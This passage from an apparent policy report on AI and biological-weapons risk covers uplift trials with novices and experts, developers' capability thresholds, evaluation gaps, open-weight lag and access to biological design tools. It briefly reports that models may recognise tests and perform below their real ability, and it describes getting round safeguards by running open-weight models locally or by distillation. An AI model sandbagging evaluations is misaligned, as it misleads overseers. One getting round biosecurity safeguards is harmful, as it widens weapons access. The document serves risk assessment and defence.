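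A scenario about a wider pool has many possible attackers, most of whom fail, and an agent that scientists already know. The number of people who could succeed is the main thing that changes from year to year. A scenario about a higher ceiling may involve one attempt by a team with doctorates and a proper laboratory, and its main uncertainty is whether the new agent works as designed. Chan and colleagues warn against treating all design as one ability, since predicting a protein's structure is very different from producing a viable organism with hazardous properties. They found no published study in which researchers experimentally validated a new human pathogen designed by AI. Righetti deals mostly with the wider pool, and so suggests reading the report's estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

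More capable biological weapons could also change motives. According to Sandbrink, the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops. Iraq never used its own, probably because it doubted that they would work and feared retaliation. If AI made such weapons more predictable, some governments might no longer have reasons to avoid them.

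The safeguards differ too. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor accounts for misuse. These measures work best against people who depend on the chatbot. Most specialised biological tools work on sequences or structures and, as Chan and colleagues explain, cannot assess a user's intent, so they cannot refuse requests in the same way. Protection then depends more on who can obtain the tool and its training data. A state can build its own tools, so the remaining safeguards against states are export controls, inspections and deterrence. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that sets out nine strategies aimed at a range of actors. The report's recommendations include protecting biological tools and datasets.

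Sandbrink's distinction has become less clear as the technologies combine. A reporter for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results. An agent that runs the tool and explains its output would remove much of that difficulty. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can already manage initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise needed to use them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects agents increasingly to coordinate several tools across a whole workflow (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026).

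In the worst combination, AI raises the ceiling of capability and many people gain access to it. However, designing something that works is much harder than operating a tool, and Lee and colleagues call for separate tests of agents' design abilities. A near-term scenario in which beginners gain the abilities of a specialist team needs evidence from such tests.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

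How far AI widens the pool of capable actors depends heavily on whether it can replace tacit knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it mostly cannot, drawing largely on interviews with people who worked in the American and Soviet weapons programmes.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes a factory in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce an anthrax weapon developed at a Russian institute, despite receiving extensive protocols and samples. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took years of further testing. In the Hear This Idea interview, she adds that leading virologists at another Soviet institute needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced colleagues to train them. Veterans of the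 American programme, which started from nothing, thought it had needed about two decades.

Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have personal skill, some of it unconscious. Teams have communal knowledge, which no member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team splits up. Organisations have habits of working that help or hinder learning. Secret programmes keep people apart to avoid detection, which prevents them from learning from each other.

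On this view, an AI model supplies only more instructions. A beginner cannot tell when instructions are wrong, and even correct ones need adapting to local conditions. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* similarly argues that an untrained person's work in an improvised laboratory might fail for weeks before they understood why, if they ever did.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and conclude that language models can put into words what makes such projects succeed. They also judge that models from 2024 already gave accurate guidance on a demanding biological task. The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do without an organisation, but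 it is weaker evidence about biology, where the material is alive and behaves less predictably. The accuracy of a model's guidance also does not show that a novice could follow it.

Other critics, according to Righetti, argue that the historical evidence is out of date because many of the classic cases come from the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory methods have since become simpler and training easier to find. Some knowledge may also have seemed tacit only because no one could keep it all in mind. In 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions meant to test hands-on knowledge. Götting, whose team wrote the test, suggested to Transformer that a model can connect many scattered facts without the years of experience that people need.

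Sandbrink expects AI to do little to reduce the need for "somatic" knowledge, such as the muscle memory for handling equipment, until robots take over the work. "Weak" tacit knowledge, which people could write down but usually don't, is much easier for a model to supply. Sandbrink thinks that AI could also reduce the need for communal knowledge, but part of the disagreement with Ouagrham-Gormley is over what that term means. Sandbrink uses it for the combination of expertise from several fields, which a model trained on all of those fields can plausibly provide. Ouagrham-Gormley uses it for the understanding that a team builds up by working together on one problem, and it is much less clear that a model can provide that.

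Automation may eventually weaken the somatic barrier. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system of AI agents and a two-armed robot that grew and maintained cells about as well as people do. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) suggests that partial automation may spread skills whose absence used to be a barrier, but calls the evidence on AI and biological weapons limited and contested. A home laboratory is unlikely to have such a robot soon, so a scenario that relies on one has to explain how the actor gets access.

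The trial with 153 novices is still the best direct evidence on complete beginners, and its result supports Ouagrham-Gormley's position. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on that trial, also reports that participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a demonstration conveys manual skill better than text. But the models in the trial are now well over a year old, and a model that watched a beginner work and corrected mistakes as they happened would be much closer to a teacher.

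Her argument is less reassuring about people with some training. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to test its advice in the laboratory. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Her historical cases involve large programmes that had to produce weapons in quantity and coordinate many people. A small group trying to start an epidemic would avoid some of those difficulties but would also lack a large team's knowledge. The most plausible near-term actor is therefore probably someone with relevant training and a specific gap that AI could fill. A scenario about complete beginners needs a better explanation of how they acquire each kind of tacit knowledge.

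### Would the actor have failed without AI?

A successful attacker who used AI might have succeeded without it. Righetti requires AI to play "a major counterfactual role relative to other tools". Peppin and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the danger that AI adds to what existing tools make possible.

Writing the scenario twice helps test whether AI adds risk. The second version keeps the same actor, date and defenders but replaces AI with the best alternative, such as search engines, textbooks, videos or a knowledgeable acquaintance. If the actor succeeds in both versions, AI may have saved time but did not cause the harm. If the actor fails in both, AI was not enough. The scenario is evidence of added risk only if AI changes the outcome or at least makes success more likely. For example, if the chance of success is 2% without AI and 6% with it, AI accounts for two-thirds of the risk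 from that attempt.

The second version also has to cover whether the actor would have tried at all. Sandbrink points out that if AI makes a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more people may attempt it, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds. This could add to the risk even if the AI gave no useful help.

The answer also depends on which models the author removes from the scenario. Suppose that any one of three freely downloadable models would have been enough for the attacker. Removing one changes nothing, so each developer can truthfully report that its own model added no risk, even though the attacker would have failed without AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably compare it with the models already available, but a government that wants to know how AI as a whole has changed the risk has to consider what would happen without any of them.

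The model's effect on the untrained group that gave up in 2026 and got further in 2028 is the difference between how far the group got in 2028 and how far it would have got that year without the model. The 2026 attempt is a poor baseline because the members have since learned from their mistakes, and equipment may have become cheaper or easier to use. If the group would have got just as far without the model, its progress came from practice and better equipment.

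## Capability thresholds: how they are worded and measured

In the scenario, the untrained group gets further in 2028 because a new model can coach a beginner "about as well as an experienced technician". This capability threshold is too vague. Two evaluators could test the same model and honestly disagree about whether it meets the threshold, because the wording leaves unclear who counts as a beginner, which problems the model has to solve and how well an experienced technician coaches.

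### The parts of a threshold

A usable threshold names an actor, a task, a baseline, a measure and a size of effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Amazon, specifies all five for a study of people planning attacks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. For biology, the actor has passed at least one university-level course in a field such as microbiology but has not finished a degree in the life sciences. The task is to write a plan for an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The baseline is an ordinary search engine. The measure is specialists' scores for the accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success of each stage of the plan, given without knowing which plans had AI help. An effect counts only if it is large enough to matter and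 statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

Gupta and colleagues also distinguish between help with writing a plan and help with improving one. Some participants used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and then used the model to improve it. A model could be good at one kind of help and poor at the other. The untrained group, which returns to an old plan after two years, mainly needs help with improving it.

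Filling in the same parts turns the phrase about the technician into something an evaluator could test:

| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Actor | Adults with at least one university biology course, no biology degree and at most two weeks of laboratory experience |
| Task | Finishing a fixed set of harmless laboratory exercises, alone, within eight weeks |
| Baseline | The same exercises with the internet but no language model |
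| Measure | The share of people who finish the whole set, according to assessors who do not know who had the model |
| Size of effect | At least twice as many people finish with the model |

The rewritten version has two drawbacks. It leaves out the technician, and restoring one would require a third group of participants with a human coach. It also relies on substitute exercises, because running the trial with a dangerous agent would be unethical, so a pass or a fail is always evidence about the substitute rather than the real task.

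An author who chooses to word a threshold as a ratio, such as "twice as many" successes, should also give the starting rate, because a ratio alone can mislead. If AI raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it doubles the risk from each attempt but adds one success per thousand attempts. If it raises the rate from 50% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.2, but it adds 100 successes per thousand.

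The table still lacks a rule for unclear results. One option is to count a threshold as crossed only if the evidence proves it, and another is to count it as crossed unless the evidence rules it out. The two rules often lead to opposite conclusions when a trial is small, and most trials in this field are small.

### How the developers word theirs

The large AI companies publish their own thresholds in safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards they will add when a model reaches each threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses nearly the same wording for its second and third risk tiers.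 Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, has one "critical" level for biological weapons and, since April 2026, a less severe "tracked" level below it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 distinguishes known weapons from novel ones.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | With what | Compared with what | How much help counts |
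|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole technical process | Not stated | Enough to do it |
| Google, tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | "Reference scenarios" | No generative AI | A material risk of significant but not severe harm |
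| Google, critical | Actors with low to medium resources | "Reference scenarios" | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Obtaining and using weapons that could be catastrophic | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-resourced team | Designing and using a new weapon, from start to finish | The best AI models of 2023 | Replacing a world-leading specialist |

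None of these entries states its threshold as a number that a model test could produce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies and finds that their lower thresholds describe much the same thing, substantial help for people with modest training who want a known weapon, but that the agreement is only in the wording. Two companies could use the same wording and still run different tests, with different pass marks and different participants.

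Adjacent levels can also be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's examples of its lowest tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures. Its next tier includes "accurate and successful troubleshooting" of the kind a specialist could offer. An evaluator could reasonably place a transcript of a model helping someone through a failed experiment in either tier.

Google defines its threshold by the harm that would follow, while OpenAI defines its threshold by what the model can do. The same model could therefore reach High at OpenAI and stay below the critical level at Google, if Google's staff thought few people would try to misuse it or that other barriers would stop them. Google's approach is closer to what a government wants to know, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the published framework does not describe the reference scenarios. A company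 that uses scenarios to define its thresholds should publish at least the scenarios' actors and assumptions.

The baselines differ too. All three companies use a baseline fixed in the past for at least one entry in the table, which keeps the threshold from rising as models improve. If evaluators compared each new model only with the previous one, each small improvement in a long series could look negligible. But a fixed baseline is hard to test against, because evaluators can't give participants the internet as it was in 2021. The 2025 trial with 153 novices needed firewalls to keep AI summaries out of the comparison group's search results.

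Google uses a second baseline later, when it decides whether a release is acceptable. It considers whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release may then add little risk. Three developers who reasoned this way could each truthfully say that they had added no risk.

The upper thresholds have less in common, and Anthropic has rewritten its own. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in April that many models already met this wording if it was read literally, but argued that the literal reading missed the real danger. Anthropic (2026) then changed the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now applies to models that could replace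 one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists for a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates. The harm must now be comparable to that of Covid-19, or worse.

Anthropic lowered the amount of harm that counts and raised the amount of help a model must give. The second change matters more for current models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the new threshold, but added that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, that would have been close to an admission that the model had crossed. The change is defensible, because a threshold that many models already meet is no use for deciding when to act, and the new one describes the danger more exactly. But when a developer changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have a reason to discount the claim that no model has crossed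 it. A scenario that relies on a company's threshold should give its version and date, since even the July 2026 comparison by Anterola and colleagues used wording for the upper threshold that Anthropic had already replaced.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and described threat scenarios that could lead to each. A model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of those scenarios, and the high level if it gave significant help without making the scenario possible. The word "uniquely" makes the critical threshold hard to meet, because if two models could each enable a scenario, neither would do so uniquely.

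The companies also differ in whether they name their tests in advance. OpenAI sets performance levels beforehand that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, then makes an overall judgement. Anthropic no longer specifies in its policy which evaluations will determine this, because it thinks the science is moving too fast. Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic's approach lets evaluators drop a test that is no longer informative, but it also means that developers choose the evidence after they have seen how their model performs.

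### What the tests have found

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known written test. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built it from 322 questions, many with images, about practical virology laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up. In the main format, an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialisms. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models scored about 52% by April 2026. This is strong evidence that models contain knowledge that virologists usually gain through laboratory work, but it does not establish that anyone else can use that knowledge.

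Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested that next step with computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The 4.16-fold gain in novices' accuracy over using the internet alone comes from this study. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.63 to 6.87, so even the low end is a large effect. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

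*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial with 153 novices that comes very close to the rewritten threshold in the table. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The exercises stood in for the laboratory work of making a virus, and three of them formed the core of the trial. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished all three.

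This result does not prove that AI did not help, though people often cite it as proof. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a large drop in the completion rate, no change, or more than a doubling. The organisers had planned the trial assuming that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected many more finishers than there were. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

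The result is more informative in absolute terms. A rough calculation from the same counts suggests that AI enabled at most about 7 more people in every 100 to finish. A large rise in the number of successful novices is therefore unlikely, but AI could still have doubled a small number.

The AI group appeared to make more partial progress and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the exercise on growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

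Whether the models of mid-2025 count as having crossed the threshold depends on the decision rule. If the uncertainty around 1.42 is skewed, as is usual for ratios, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that AI more than doubles success on a typical task. An evaluator who requires proof would conclude that the models were below the threshold, while one who treats a threshold as crossed unless the probability of crossing is under 10% would conclude that they had crossed it. Anterola and colleagues sketch a rule of the second kind. It would take effect when AI's help exceeds a ratio fixed in advance, such as two, in at least a tenth of simulated outcomes, but it would count only help with the stages that currently stop attackers.

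Gupta and colleagues found that two measures can also give different results within one study. Some plans that people wrote with AI contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, across the different kinds of weapon. But only the plans for radiological weapons, not biological ones, improved enough to meet the team's standard for uplift. A developer whose threshold mentions "expert-level instruction" would interpret these results differently from one whose threshold mentions better plans.

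Trials with experts are harder to run and have so far tested only written work. In an early trial OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on planning biological threats, with or without GPT-4. The model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, though the pattern fits the suspicion that people with training benefit more from a model.

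Anthropic has since made such trials a regular part of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to a summary by Anterola and colleagues, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a laboratory protocol as those without it, and participants with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just under a warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. Experts then judged the next version, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the reports gave no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was below 2 or whether the later dip was real. The difference was clearer in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. In a trial with 33 participants, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference, but none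 of the plans was fully workable.

### Why tests and laboratory results disagree

Models beat most virologists on a test of practical knowledge, yet hardly any novices with models finished the laboratory work. Part of this gap appears before laboratory work begins. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, which was done at a computer, novices with models did worse than the models did alone. An expert who writes a test question has already decided which details matter and used the right terms, while a novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not know what to mention.

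About 40% of the laboratory novices with AI never uploaded an image to a model, although a picture is often the easiest way for a beginner to describe a problem. But heavier use of the models did not predict success, so using them more would probably not have been enough.

Novices also have trouble catching mistakes. For the exercise on assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. An error that would lose one mark on a written test can ruin every later step in a laboratory. Suppose that a job needs five correct answers in a row and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A user who believes every answer will succeed 33% of the time (0.8^5), while one who catches half the errors will succeed 59% of the time (0.9^5). The figures are invented,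 but they illustrate how the same model can be much more useful to someone with training.

Only some of the evidence supports the usual explanation for the gap between tests and laboratory results, which is that laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, or practical skill that text cannot convey. The novices' preference for YouTube fits this explanation. But more than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. People did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models' errors got in the way. Better models could remove that obstacle without a robot or human teacher, so the gap may shrink faster than the tacit knowledge explanation implies.

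The laboratory trial, like the tests, only approximates an attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to acquire anything or hide, which made the trial easier than an attack. However, they could not practise or read outside their sessions, work together or carry on after eight weeks, as a determined group could. Both the trial and the tests also leave much of the risk chain unmeasured. Anterola and colleagues note that most evaluations concentrate on ideas and protocols, while the later stages, including release, have no agreed test.

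Written tests are therefore most useful for ruling capabilities out. OpenAI says that some of its own evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it is above. A model that cannot answer a virologist's questions is unlikely to be a good coach. But the tests can no longer rule anything out once every new model scores highly, and models have already reached the ceiling on one set of long questions about planning biological threats. Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological evaluation that covered the whole chain, that several organisations accepted and on which models could still score higher, and found none. The remaining option is trials with people, which are slow and expensive, and newer models have usually overtaken the one tested by the time the results appear.

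### Where the newest models stand

Two of the three companies already treat their models as having crossed the lower threshold. Anthropic has done so since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI since it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks online, in July 2025. Both acted as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5, released that August, could help a novice to this extent, but it could not rule this out. It kept the High classification for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, while describing the model's biological uplift as modest. Google concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was still below its critical level.

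A scenario whose decisive event in 2028 is that "a model crosses the lower threshold" is therefore out of date by two of the developers' own accounts. Its author would need a stricter and more measurable event, such as a trial in which novices with AI clearly outperform the comparison group in the laboratory, or a change in who can use a model without its safeguards.

The upper threshold is the one still in question, and Anthropic has become less confident in its public judgements that its models fall below it. In April 2026, the company reported of Mythos Preview that no single plan was both much better because of the model and likely to succeed. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical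 background to make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts who design new ones. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the upper threshold either.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, examined the public evidence on chemical and biological (CB) risk from Mythos 5.1. Most of Anthropic's case rested on experts who found that the model lacked strategic judgement and original ideas, and that its confidence in its technical advice was too unreliable. The reviewers point out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

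A small number of attempts limits how reassuring a result can be. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.74^10). This calculation somewhat understates Anthropic's evidence, because experts who explain in detail why a plan would fail provide more information than a simple count. But it also doesn't account for the chance that a different expert would have used the model better.

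Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the newest model was below the upper threshold, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The results so far give his doubt some support. To predict a jump, an evaluator needs a measure that rises steadily as models improve, but results in the trials with experts rose and then fell. Anterola and colleagues raise another possible reason for the fall. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then perform below their real ability.

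Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical level as a safety margin, so that a warning comes before the next round of testing could be too late. This works well if abilities grow gradually, but if one new model passes both thresholds at once, the alert gives no advance warning. A scenario writer can cover this possibility without predicting it by writing one version in which evaluators get a year's warning and another in which they learn of the new capability only after release.

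### Specialised tools

Biological tools need a different kind of threshold, based on what they let a competent biologist do that was previously impossible or far slower. A trial with novices would reveal little about a model that predicts how a change to a protein will affect its function, because such a model does not provide coaching.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possible harm. Governments have long singled out certain kinds of biological experiment for extra review because of what the results could make possible, and the paper proposes applying this experience to AI models trained on biological data. It argues that evaluators should give priority to the few capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and should check for them before a developer releases the model. This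 would leave most tools unaffected. Of the five parts, a list of capabilities settles the task, but someone still has to decide how accurate a tool must be to count and what to compare it with.

The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, instead ranks existing tools. It assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the highest, "red" category for potential misuse. Of those 13, 8 were fully open for anyone to download. Officials can use the ranking to decide which tools to look at first, and its most useful finding is the overlap between high risk and open access. The index does not measure uplift, because it did not compare biologists who were given the tools with a group who worked without them.

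RAND has also published a scoring method, in *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2025), which focuses on how far a tool could help someone alter selected properties of viruses. Scoring makes experts apply the same criteria to every tool and shows where they disagree. But people easily mistake scores for quantities. A tool that scores 4 is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 2, and neither score is a probability that a scenario writer could use in a calculation.

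Design tools are also harder to test than chatbots. The only sure way to find out whether a tool can design something dangerous is to make the design and try it, which would create the danger the test is meant to prevent. Evaluators therefore have to use harmless stand-ins and judge how well success with them would carry over to dangerous designs. Careful evaluators may accept the same test results and still differ on that judgment.

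### When an agent runs the tools

Neither set of thresholds accounts for agents that combine language models with biological tools. An evaluator who rates a biological tool usually assumes that only an expert can run it, and an evaluator who tests a chatbot with novices may give them only the chatbot. Suppose a tool has a worrying capability but only a few hundred people can operate it, and a language model falls short of its own threshold because it is poor at design. An agent that combines the two could let someone use the tool who could never have used it alone. Neither evaluation would have revealed this, and neither developer would have changed anything.

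Lee and colleagues found that AI agents can manage initial interactions with biological tools, which suggests that this is already starting to happen. General-purpose models are also taking over some of the tools' work. Anterola and colleagues describe a test of predicting what biological sequences would do and designing new ones, in which Mythos Preview scored higher than three-quarters of the human participants. Anthropic treated this as an early sign of the ability to design novel biological agents, which is necessary but not sufficient for crossing its upper threshold.

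Some of the developers' wording already allows for models combined with other tools. OpenAI's highest tier covers a model that uses connected tools and equipment to complete the whole process without human help, and Google tries to test models with the kinds of software that people are likely to build around them. Published measurements of these combinations lag behind the wording. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI has evaluations of agents with biological tools but has not published how they work.

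A testable threshold for an agent has to describe the whole system, including the language model, the tools it can call, the person supervising it and the amount of computing it may use. In tests on a simulated company network, agents got up to 59% further when evaluators allowed them enough computing to process ten times as much text, with no sign of levelling off. If the same holds in biology, an agent that fails under a low computing limit may pass under a higher one, and a result reported without the limit is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do with the same system.

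## Access: who can use a capability, and under what conditions

A dangerous capability adds nothing to the risk from a group that cannot use it, however well the model did in testing. Suppose that 100 people in the world want to start an outbreak, and that a model would raise each one's chance of success by one percentage point. If all of them can use it, the expected number of successful attacks rises by one. If checks keep out 95 of them, it rises by 0.05. (The figures are invented, and the five who get past the checks may well be the most able.)

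Access widens from the developer's staff to vetted users, then to the paying public, and finally to anyone who can download the model. Theft can bypass all of these restrictions. For each level, a scenario has to state who has access, what the developer refuses or monitors, and whether anyone can undo the release.

### From internal use to theft

When a developer keeps a model to itself, only employees and contractors can use it. A scenario's author still has to decide how many of them can use a version without the usual refusals, whether anyone reads their logs, and whether any of them might want to cause harm. The developer can switch the model off at any time, but outsiders see less of what such models can do, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). A government might learn of a capability months after staff started using it.

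Under vetted access, a developer lets selected outsiders use a model. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, to biodefence partners, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. A scenario that assumes vetted access should state who vets users, on what evidence, and whether the model refuses fewer of their requests than it would from the public. The developer can cancel a user's account, but the user keeps any designs already saved.

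Almost anyone in a permitted country can open an account with a public service, so refusals and monitoring are the main barriers to misuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that refusal rates on prompts that a public model should decline differed by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models from ten developers. "A chatbot with safeguards" is therefore too vague for a scenario, and naming the company may not be enough, because a company's older models often have weaker filters than its newest. The developer can withdraw a model, tighten its filters or close accounts, but people whose accounts are closed may open new ones.

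Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can neither see what users do with it nor enforce its refusals. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, notes that people who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". A scenario should also specify the actor's hardware, because the largest open models do not run on a home computer. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the best models by a year or less. An actor who won't rent computing power may therefore have to wait that long for capabilities the best models already have.

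Who can use a model after its weights are stolen depends on whether the thief shares them. A state will probably keep them for its own staff, while a criminal who posts them online in effect makes the model open-weight. The developer may not know about the theft and cannot reverse it.

A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on threats found on its own service, attributes more than 151 million distillation exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even when the copied answers contain little biology. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. A scenario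 that relies on a public service's refusals should therefore account for the possibility that another developer copies the model and publishes the copy.

### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in general ability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber abilities, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from a previous six to ten months, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October.

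None of these figures is about biology. The closest measurement is from the non-profit SaferAI, which found the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leaders on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model refused none of the tasks. The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones, across 17 benchmarks in total. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, so the longer figure could be more accurate for an unfamiliar task such as coaching a beginner.

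Four to ten months is a sensible assumption for the lag between closed and open models until somebody measures it properly in biology. In the running example, the untrained group downloads its coach in early 2028. If that means February, the best closed models could first do the same job between April and October 2027. Until the open release, the group would have to get past a company's safeguards to use such a coach, and afterwards only barriers outside the model would remain. AISI describes the lag in cyber abilities as preparation time for defenders. In biology too, a government could use the lag to improve suppliers' checks before it needs them.

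The lag is an average of past release decisions by a few companies, and it could change suddenly. The early-2028 release might never happen if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models, or it could come sooner if one company released the weights of an unusually capable model.

The lag between closed and open models is also little help in judging whether open models are already good enough to be dangerous. Claude Opus 4 scores 143 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150. As a precaution, their developers treated both as over the lower biological threshold. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. The index measures general ability, so Kimi may still be worse at biology. But a scenario set in 2028 can't be built on the assumption that only closed models have reached that level.

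Refusals further narrow the practical gap between open-weight and closed models. An attacker may find a model that is six months behind but answers every question more useful than the newest one. In SecureBio's tests, the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts, and the strongest safeguards were in a few closed models.

### Specialised tools are mostly unguarded

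Universities build most of the publicly documented biological tools and normally share their work, so the usual picture of open models catching up with a guarded leader is wrong for these tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguard, and more than half of those are frontier language models. Without the language models, the share falls to 1.4%, or fewer than 20 tools.

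How many models count as "open" depends on the definition. About 58% provide the code to run the model and 46% share their training data, but only 23% publish weights. The last figure probably understates how available the tools are, because a competent user with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model, and most biological tools are small enough to make this affordable. But a beginner might find none of these files useful. Only 3.8% of the models are available solely through an API, which lets users send requests to a model without having a copy of it.

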